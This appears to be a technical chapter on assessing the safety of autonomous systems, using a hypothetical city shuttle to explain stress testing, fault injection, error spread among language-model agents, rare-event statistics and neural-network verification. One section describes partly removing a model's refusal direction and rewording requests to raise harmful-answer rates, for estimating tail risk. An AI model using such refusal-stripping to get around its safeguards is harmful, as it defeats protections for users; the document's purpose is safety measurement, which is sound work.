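An early use was on ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing the system. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

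In several of these cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulation allows a pilot to respond. One pilot was told to climb and began to do so after a normal delay, but by then the aircraft was below the other one, so climbing brought the two closer.

The encounters behind the 18% figure began in risky positions and the search steered them towards collision, so the figure is not an accident rate. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters without such steering, another version of ACAS X had a near collision about once in 5,700 encounters. Finding failures by random simulation would therefore have taken much longer. In an earlier paper on the same application, Lee, Kochenderfer and Mengshoel report that their search was significantly better than random sampling at finding near collisions and at finding likely ones.

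Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied a version of the method to ships. Their search steered two ships near a third, which had collision-avoidance software. It could give each of the two up to five new waypoints, with limits on how sharply the ship turned. They trained three learning algorithms five times each on 100 traffic situations, and each run took about five to eight days on 64 processor cores. On average, the three algorithms caused collisions in 66.8%, 65.2% and 51.8% of the situations.

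We can learn little from these rates about danger at sea. The software could respond to only one ship at a time, which was a known weakness, and the reward guided the other two ships towards an interception. Their courses were smooth, but real captains rarely try to cause a collision. The study is more useful for learning how to search. In one situation, the algorithm with the lowest average found a collision that the other two had missed, because it was more likely to turn sharply, but in another it missed a collision that both of the others found. A team that has the resources should run more than one kind of search.

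### Breaking the joints on purpose

The disturbances so far come from outside the shuttle. In fault injection, testers also corrupt the messages that pass between its components. Sitorus and colleagues' simulator shows where they can do this. It consists of separate modules that exchange data only at set moments, according to

u(t) = L y(t),

where y lists every module's outputs, u lists every module's inputs, and L records which output feeds which input. A tester can intercept y on its way and pass on something else:

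| Fault | What the tester does | Question for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | Repeats an old message as if it were new | What does the planner do with obstacle positions from one second ago, when the shuttle has since moved 10 metres? |
| Delayed | Holds a correct message back | How late can a brake request arrive? |
| Missing | Deletes the message | Does the planner treat silence from the lidar detector as an empty road? |
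| Contradictory | Makes two sources disagree | Which one prevails if the camera network reports a clear road and the lidar detector an obstacle? |

In the crosswalk scene, the shuttle has 5 metres to spare on a dry road, so it can tolerate a half-second delay in the brake request. In rain it has 2.5 metres to spare and can tolerate only a quarter of a second. A team that injected a 0.4-second delay only in dry weather would see the shuttle pass the test, and might wrongly conclude that such delays are harmless. It is better to let the search program vary the faults and the weather together.

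Fault injection also shows whether a system's automatic checks work. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs with the help of language models. Wu found that 67 of its checks had been running empty commands for months and could not have detected anything. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each check raises an alarm.

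### How one agent's mistake becomes another's fact

Corrupted messages are especially hard to notice when the components are language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and pass on the results as text. Suppose the shuttle company has one agent summarise each day's incident logs, a second rate the safety of each route and a third draft the timetable. One night a log fails to load, and the first agent writes that Elm Street had no incidents. The second then rates Elm Street as safe, and the third adds services past the school there.

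A similar failure occurred in Wu's system, where a logging bug saved a web error page as if it were data. The next language model read the page and wrote a confident industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, an AI company. The system sent this analysis to its user as a routine digest, and every automatic test still passed. A conventional program would probably have failed on the error page, but a language model can turn almost any text into a plausible report.

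Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a false claim spreads. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or would fall apart without it. If s_j is the probability that agent j has adopted the claim, and β is the chance that reading an adopter's output passes it on, an agent that has not yet adopted it does so in the next round with probability

1 − the product of (1 − β s_j) over every agent j that it reads.

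Xie and colleagues planted false claims in groups of agents and fitted two rates to the results. In each round, a message from one adopter persuades an agent with probability β, and an agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ. Where agents communicated without a central coordinator, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025. An agent that reads messages from three adopters therefore has a 1 − 0.63³, or 75%, chance of adopting the claim in one round, and then a 2.5% chance per round of dropping it. By the end, the claim had reached 98% of agents. In layered groups, where work passes from one agent to the next, β was 0.92. The formula treats each message as an independent attempt at persuasion, which is doubtful if the agents share a model and its errors.

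*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a false claim can persist in shared memory after a conversation ends, because agents store unverified claims and reuse them.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified what went wrong in 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. A run could have more than one kind of failure. Agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of runs, and 83.4% had a problem in how the group reached agreement, such as settling too early.

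A run that ends with a wrong answer has nearly always failed to recover from something, so the first figure is less striking than it looks. The comparison with 500 successful runs is more useful. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed runs. Failures to recover occurred in 37% of successful runs and 94% of failed ones, and agents persisted with a wrong framing of the question in 8% of successful runs and 60% of failed ones. In most successful runs the agents had also made mistakes, but they were better at correcting them.

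In one study, giving agents access to source documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of multi-step questions. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The study used open-weight models and mostly question-and-answer tasks, so the percentages may not apply to stronger models or to agents that work through files and tools.

Wu sorted 22 incidents from the assistant by how each error escaped notice:

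- a skipped setup step or a faulty diagnostic tool: 8;
- an error message that some layer swallowed or stripped of its cause: 5;
- a design assumption that didn't hold in practice: 4;
- a language model that turned an error into a false report: 4;
- a quirk of the operating environment: 1.

People reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures. The ones that lasted longest, up to 60 days, were in the connections between components, where no test ran. These incidents come from a single system, whose owner classified them with an AI collaborator, and the count leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet. But benchmark studies like Pitre and colleagues' would miss most of these incidents, because the system appeared to be working.

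### Tracing a failure to its source

Engineers start from the log and look for the first wrong message. *Aegis* (2025) applies this rule to 142 failed runs by language-model agents, treating the first unsuccessful subtask as the root cause of whatever followed. Even with a full log, people disagree about where the first error is. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators all chose the same step in 73.88% of cases, and at least two agreed in 95.90%. The rule also works badly when no single message is wrong, as with the flickering bus label and the noise filter.

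A stronger test is to correct the suspect message and run the rest again. For the timetable, engineers would replace the false summary of Elm Street with a true one and change nothing else. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so one repetition proves little. If 18 of 20 reruns with the false summary add the dangerous services, and only 3 of 20 with the true one do, the summary is the main cause. The 3 failures with the true summary suggest a separate problem in a later agent.

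Engineers can also ask the agents which component caused a failure. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), each agent reviews the session and votes privately. The candidates include software, hardware and people as well as agents. The researchers tested this on recorded failures, including sessions from a rehabilitation system and a trading system in which they had planted the faults. Private votes were more accurate than a single language-model judge in all nine combinations of model and test set, by up to 50 percentage points. When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they tended to blame the same component, often the wrong one, so investigators should collect the votes before any discussion.

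Naming a single cause can also end an investigation too soon. In the reports, Wu looks for a trigger, something that amplified it and something that concealed it. For the false news digest, these might be the failed web request, the bug that saved the error page as data, and the lack of any check on what the model was reading. Fixing only the web request would leave the system able to produce another false digest from the next error.

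### When the search finds nothing

In the other 82 aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues could not say whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it. The ship study contains examples of both. In two situations no algorithm found a collision, because the other ships were too slow, too far away or on the wrong course to reach the third. In another, one algorithm found nothing while the other two found collisions. Someone with only that algorithm's results could not have told these cases apart.

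Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe after a search finds no failures. A large random sample of ordinary driving supports a numerical estimate, though rare failures call for special methods such as importance sampling. A directed search doesn't support one, because the search itself determines which cases are tested. The team can at least test the search by planting a fault of the kind they fear and checking that the search finds it. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find similar faults in the real system is very weak evidence that there are none.

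The simulator may also be wrong. Lee and colleagues' simulation had noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so it could not reveal failures that depend on a noisy sensor or a pilot who ignores the advice. A simulator can also match typical conditions but miss extreme ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a toy example in which the median message delay is 14 in reality and 15 in simulation, but the longest delay is 50 in reality and only 32 in simulation. If the shuttle fails only at delays above 40, no search in that simulator will find the failure.

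Some teams speed up the search with a surrogate, a fast learned approximation of the system's behaviour, but this adds another source of error. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) corrects the surrogate as real test results arrive, but still depends on a reasonably good starting point. The shuttle team should repeat a sample of its simulated runs on a test track, including some that the shuttle passed, because repeating only the failures would reveal false alarms but not dangers the simulation missed.

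### Repairs that hide the problem

Suppose the team fixes the crosswalk failure by making the shuttle slow to 8 metres per second whenever it detects both rain and glare. The shuttle now stops with nearly 5 metres to spare. The same search finds only failures involving hasty pedestrians, and the failure rate in the scene falls from 0.6% to 0.1%. But the repair covers only the conditions in the example that the search had found. In rain without glare, the shuttle still has only 2.5 metres to spare, so a late brake request would put it in the crosswalk as before. Slowing down in all rain would raise that margin to 8 metres and fix both problems.

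Sitorus and colleagues show that a search trained to find failures in one version of a system can make a later version look safer than it is. Their trained search caused collisions in 68 of the 100 situations with the ship's original software. When they changed the software so that the ship avoided others by turning to port instead of starboard, the same search caused collisions in only 19. After they retrained the search on both versions, it caused collisions in 55, so much of the apparent improvement came from using a search trained on the old software.

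Wu found a similar limit in automatic checks written after past incidents. In a review of 15 incidents, the checks had prevented none but blocked 87% from recurring. The checks are worth having, as long as nobody takes a clean result as evidence against new kinds of failure.

The way a team counts failures can also make a repair or a search look more effective than it is. A search that starts from known failures tends to find them again, and a failure recorded during training may belong to an earlier version of the system. *DreamTest* (2026) addresses both problems by rerunning every case on the final version and counting only new failures.

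Lee and colleagues also propose a check for repairs called differential stress testing, which runs the old and new versions side by side and rewards a search algorithm for finding disturbances that make only the new one fail. This would suit a change like Waymo's August 2025 release, in which a new prediction method triggered a dormant fault. The shuttle team could also withhold some known failures from the programmers who write the repair. If the repaired shuttle still fails those cases, the programmers have probably fixed the examples they saw without fixing the cause.

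## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Suppose the search in simulation no longer finds anything new, and the prototype shuttles have never hurt anyone. The city still has to work out whether the fleet will meet its target of at most one fatal event in 10 million hours, using a record that contains no fatal events.

### The rule of three

Assume that fatal events are independent and occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of a clean record over N hours is then

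e^(−λN).

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To get a 95% upper bound, we find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/N = 2.996/N, or about 3/N.

This is the rule of three. The shuttles need 30 million hours without a fatal event to bring 3/N down to one in 10 million. The full fleet runs 2 million hours a year, so this would take 15 years. After one year without a fatal event, the bound is still 15 times the target.

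The "95%" means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5%, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It does not mean that the shuttles have a 95% probability of being safe enough.

A system that meets the target can easily fail this test. A fleet that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of running 30 million hours without a fatal event, and a fleet ten times safer has a 74% chance. If one fatal event occurs, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the shuttles would need 47 million hours, or nearly 24 years.

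Driverless cars are usually compared with human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless car must travel 275 million miles without a fatal event to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimated that testing would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim, and concluded that test driving alone could not supply the evidence. A larger fleet covers the miles faster but exposes more people to a system that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

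### Why more testing doesn't close the gap

Two papers from 1993 make the general argument as it applies to software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

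Fixing each bug as it is found and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this method on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. The early bugs are easy to find because they cause most of the failures, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

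Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. But a flight control system or a shuttle's brake controller receives ten or more inputs every second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a clean record should lead someone to expect if they know nothing else about the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, their answer for the chance of lasting another t hours is

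t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after a clean first year, an observer with no other information should give the shuttle fleet a 50% chance of a clean second year. If the fleet met its target, the chance would be 82%.

They also found diminishing returns from repairs. In one command-and-control program, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also add a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault could be. A good development process provides some reassurance, but not much. If a company has used the same process on eight products and all eight were reliable enough, the same kind of reasoning gives a 90% chance that the ninth will be too. The remaining 10% chance of a bad product is high when the requirement is one failure in a billion hours.

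Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they never proposed a numerical limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, although later writers often cited their earlier paper for one. They say the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They also note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, the doubt is about the test equipment and the method for deciding whether each result was correct.

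Such a number is sometimes unnecessary. In 1993, draft guidance for British nuclear inspectors did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to add separate protection. A shuttle could similarly have a simple emergency brake that doesn't rely on the planner, though the city would then need to know how often the brake and the planner fail together.

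### Starting with some evidence

Before a shuttle goes on the road, its team has evidence from simulations, inspections and perhaps proofs about the simpler parts. Statisticians can combine this evidence with the road record using Bayes' theorem. This usually requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Hardly anyone can justify one, and when the record contains no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior chosen.

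Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with that belief and uses the least favourable. If θ is the initial confidence in the goal and p is the bound the assessor wants to claim, the confidence after N clean hours is at least

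θe^(−εN) / (θe^(−εN) + (1 − θ)e^(−pN)).

In this worst case, a system that misses the goal is only just too dangerous to satisfy the claim, so it is as hard as possible to detect by testing.

Suppose the shuttle engineers aim for one fatal event in a billion hours, 100 times better than the city's target. The clean hours needed for 95% confidence in the target are:

| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Clean hours needed | Fleet-years |
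|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5 million | 4 |
| 50% | 30 million | 15 |
| 10% | 52 million | 26 |

Starting from even odds, the amount of testing required is about the same as under the rule of three. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. The 275 million miles fell to 69 million with 90% initial confidence and rose to 476 million with 10%.

So the argument depends on whether the 90% is justified. It might come from the record of similar systems, or from careful verification of a simple safety subsystem that can stop the shuttle whatever the planner does. But assessments made before operation can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. A company that wants to launch also has a motive to find reasons for a high number.

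The method requires much more driving after a death. For one claim about cars, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a single fatality raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard Bayesian calculation that starts with all failure rates equally likely. In the worst case, a car that meets its goal almost never kills anyone, so one death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

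Another response is staged release, in which the operator starts small and expands as safe operation accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, formalize this common practice to keep the risk at each stage acceptable. Starting small limits the harm if the system is less safe than intended. Suppose the city begins with 20 shuttles, which run 40,000 hours in a year. If their true rate of fatal events is 100 times the target, they have a 33% chance of a fatal event that year, while the full fleet would average 20 such events.

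A staged release provides little evidence at first. If 20 shuttles run for a year without an event, the upper bound on the rate is still one event in about 13,000 hours, which is 750 times the target. The first passengers and people crossing the road also take the risk before there is much evidence either way. Staged release is better than launching everything at once, but the first stage has to be justified by something other than the road record.

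### Importance sampling

Simulation can produce rare events on demand, but estimating their real frequency from those simulations is harder. Importance sampling can do this, unlike the adaptive search in the previous section, because it corrects for how much the simulation favoured dangerous cases.

As before, p(X) is the probability of a sequence X in real use. Let h(X) be 1 if the sequence ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The team draws k sequences from a different distribution q, in which failures are more common, and calculates

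P(failure) ≈ (1/k) × the sum of h(Xᵢ) × p(Xᵢ)/q(Xᵢ) over the k runs.

The ratio p/q is a weight. If the simulator makes a sequence 1,000 times more common than it really is, each occurrence counts for one thousandth. On average the estimate is exactly right, because q cancels:

the sum of q(X) × h(X) × p(X)/q(X) = the sum of p(X) × h(X) = P(failure).

Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of the shuttle on one approach in 10,000. The team makes the cyclist swerve in half of its 1,000 simulated runs, and 40 of those 500 runs end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 40 × 0.0002/1,000, or 8 collisions per million approaches. Ordinary simulation would need 125,000 runs on average to produce one collision.

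The method works badly when q gives too little probability to an important kind of failure. In the runs without a swerve, the weight is about 2, so one unexpected collision among them would add 2/1,000 to the estimate and make it about 250 times higher. If q leaves out a kind of failure, the estimate omits it too, without any warning. The ideal q would produce only failures, in proportion to how likely they are, but building it would require already knowing the probability being estimated. Engineers can instead use the failures from an earlier search to design a reasonable q, and mix in some ordinary runs as a precaution.

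### One question asked 10,000 times

A language model such as the shuttle's planner can give different outputs to the same input, so one safe answer is limited evidence that later answers will be safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how limited that evidence is. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, with no tricks to get around the models' training, and used an automatic judge to decide whether each answer was harmful.

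Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, taking the most probable choice at every step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The share of all answers that were harmful could be much lower, because a request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer on each try has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 tries.

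A single answer was also a poor way to compare models. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% on the first test but 63.9% on the second, while Phi-4 rose from 1.0% to only 27.1%.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, with a deliberately unsafe version of the same model as q:

1. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and found a direction in that activity associated with refusing.
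2. They partly removed that direction, so the altered model refused less often.
3. They kept the altered model close to the original, by blending the two or by letting the original take over after the first part of an answer.
4. They drew answers from this version, judged them and weighted each by p/q.

The method's estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, which a city buying a planner may not get. The study used single questions and models that don't reason at length before answering, so it doesn't show how well the method works on an agent that takes many steps.

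### Forecasting from the worst cases seen so far

These estimates apply to one request at a time. A widely used model receives billions of requests, and most of the danger may come from a few that the testers never tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst requests in a much smaller test to estimate how bad the worst will be in deployment.

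For each query, they measure p, the probability that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, and it spreads out the tiny probabilities so that a pattern is easier to see.

The pattern comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For many kinds of data, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that shrinks exponentially. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then far enough into the tail

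log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

which is a straight line with a negative slope a. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest scores in the test. They have some theoretical reasons to expect a Gumbel tail but no proof, so the forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the data.

Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Its share is 1/n, so

−log n = aQ(n) + b, which gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

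The published equation has log n − b, which appears to be a sign error. We convert the score back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

To see how this works for the shuttles, let each query be a street scene, and let p be the chance that the planner wrongly releases the brakes. Suppose the worst scene in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. (A real forecast would use ten points, not two.)

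| Number of scenes | −log p in the worst scene | Score | Probability in the worst scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | about 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | about 1.7% (forecast) |

The score rises by 0.405 with each tenfold increase in scenes, which divides −log p by 1.5. Here a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. With the sign in the published equation, the forecast for 10,000 scenes would be 99% instead of 0.2%. The choice of score also matters, because if we assumed that p kept growing a hundredfold at each step, it would reach 100% at 100,000 scenes and then exceed it.

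A forecast of 1.7% applies only to the worst scene. To estimate the fleet's total risk, the team also needs the probabilities for all the other scenes. Jones and colleagues found that the total can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because many small chances add up.

### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

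The average error was still large, at 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A developer could use such a forecast to decide which behaviours to investigate first, but should be reluctant to approve a release based on one.

Most of the tests by Jones and colleagues also used a convenient substitute for harm, the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence, which they calculated without sampling answers. In a smaller test that sampled answers and checked whether they contained a key term, the average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten. Angell and colleagues' method takes less computation to measure harm by sampling answers. They used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to reliably predict the worst cases in the other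 70%.

The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the methods are more interesting than the particular rates. Neither study tested a forecast at the scale of billions of queries, because measuring the true rate at that scale would cost too much.

### What breaks the estimates

**Hours of testing may not be independent.** A thousand shuttles on the same streets in the same week share weather, roadworks and software. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assuming independence can give the most optimistic result compatible with an assessor's beliefs. Past a certain point, more failure-free testing can reduce confidence. This can happen when a very long run without failures starts to suggest that the tests are too similar to reveal a fault.

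**Changed use and model updates make old evidence less relevant.** Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. A trial with real users helps, but people find new uses for a system after its release. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing a self-driving car needs after a change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles, enough for 95% confidence that it is no worse than a human driver, and the company then changes the software or moves the car to another city. If the assessor is 99% sure that the change did no harm, the car needs another 19 million clean miles. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs another 170 million. A company that updates its planner every month would never drive that many miles between updates.

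**Adversaries adapt.** Someone trying to misuse a language model reads each refusal and tries something else rather than drawing requests at random, so there is no fixed p(X) to estimate. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt. Angell and colleagues show how much an attacker might gain by rewording requests. They had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to defeat any safeguards, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, the chance rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, so an estimate based on the original wording would have been almost useless.

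**The judge of harm makes mistakes.** When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. A million answers then produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real case, so the estimate is roughly 1,000 times too high. Missed cases are harder to notice. A judge that misses half of the harmful answers at random only halves the estimate, but if a judge never recognises a certain kind of harm, the estimate for that kind will be zero however many samples the team draws.

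Road tests have a similar problem, because when a safety monitor makes a shuttle brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how analysts can reconstruct the missing outcome in simulation, but the answer depends on the simulator. They also show that records that count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The shuttle log should at least record needless stops separately from failures to stop. People should review every serious failure that the automatic judge reports and a random sample of the runs it passed.

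## Proving bounds on the combined system

A proof can cover every input in a region, while tests and samples cover only the inputs that somebody tried. For an image network, the region is usually every picture that differs from a given photo by no more than a small amount in each pixel. The proof might show that the network labels all of these pictures "bus".

### A proof by hand

Most verified networks consist of simple neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Verification software tracks ranges of values through these neurons to find how high or low the final output can go.

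Take a toy network that estimates the distance to an obstacle. Let x₁ and x₂ be changes in the brightness of two pixels, each between −1 and 1, and let y be the number of metres that these changes add to the estimate:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

The shuttle team wants to prove that y is never more than 2.

The method that needs the least computation uses intervals. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ are each at most 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose, because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and h₂ only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both be 2 at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use the same two sums in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) to show how intervals discard such connections. The error grows with depth. When they used intervals for part of a network with six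 layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds shifted by 750 or more.

A tighter method puts a straight line above each neuron. For any z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is at most z/2 + 1, so

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This time x₂ cancels, as it should, but 3 is still too high. The next step is to split the problem according to which neurons are on:

1. If h₁ is zero, then y = h₂, which is at most 2.
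2. If h₁ is positive and h₂ is zero, then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
3. If both are positive, then y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

These cases cover every input, so the claim is true. The limit can't be any smaller, because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give exactly 2.

Engineers call this procedure branch and bound. It can end with a proof or a counterexample, meaning an input that breaks the claim. If time runs out first, the claim remains unsettled. The bounds err only by being too wide, so stopping early can leave a true claim unproved but can't prove a false one, provided the software has no bugs.

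Checking every case is impractical because a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. Verifiers avoid checking most of them individually because one bound often settles a whole group, as in the first case above, where h₂ didn't need a split. But the problem is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin note, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

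### The verification competition

Developers of these tools compete every year on a shared set of instances, each made up of a network, a property to check and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. There were 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones, which fewer teams had voted to include. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It settled 2,575 regular instances, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

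The same tool won in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. This time there were 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%. The benchmarks had changed, so the higher count doesn't measure progress. Here are its results on some of them:

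| Networks | Instances | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

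Verification tools have improved a lot since researchers first tried to verify the collision-avoidance networks. Some properties then took days to check, and other checks never finished. The time limit for each property is now under two minutes.

Whether a proof is possible depends on more than size. The tool proved all 18 properties of the large image classifier, which has 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), though some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters but account for more than a third of everything left unsettled. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, use operations that are more complicated than the simple neurons above and harder to bound.

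No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign readers, which are the networks closest to the shuttle's camera network. The readers are compact and mostly use weights of +1 or −1, so tools might be able to prove properties of a better-designed network.

An unsettled instance may only need more time. Tools had 100 seconds per instance for the image classifiers and transformers, and the benchmarks' proposers had already removed the easiest cases. Another benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 properties, and only 5% timed out. But researchers had trained those networks to be provably robust, which reduces accuracy. One of them, built to tolerate changes of 8 brightness steps out of 255, is too unreliable for a city shuttle's cameras because it labels only 57% of ordinary test pictures correctly and the tool could prove robustness for only 35%.

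The verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a proof. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while the winner reported 123. ACT's result may be a real advance, but the benchmark leaves out nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so it could hardly expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The winner gave one, and the runner-up, vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

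### The distance to large language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies related methods to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It tries to certify that the model's next token (a word or part of one) stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change very slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. It had certified 54% with a smaller safety margin, but some certificates at that margin were wrong.

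GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a stable next token doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Proving a property of all possible prompts is harder still, because the number of prompts grows exponentially with length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. A verifier without access to the model's internals may have to test them all. Proofs become practical only if the permitted prompts have a compact description, such as a fixed format.

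The shuttle team therefore can't expect to prove much about its vision-language planner. It can instead add a simple brake rule that overrides the planner whenever an obstacle is too close, and prove that the rule works.

### From the network to the vehicle

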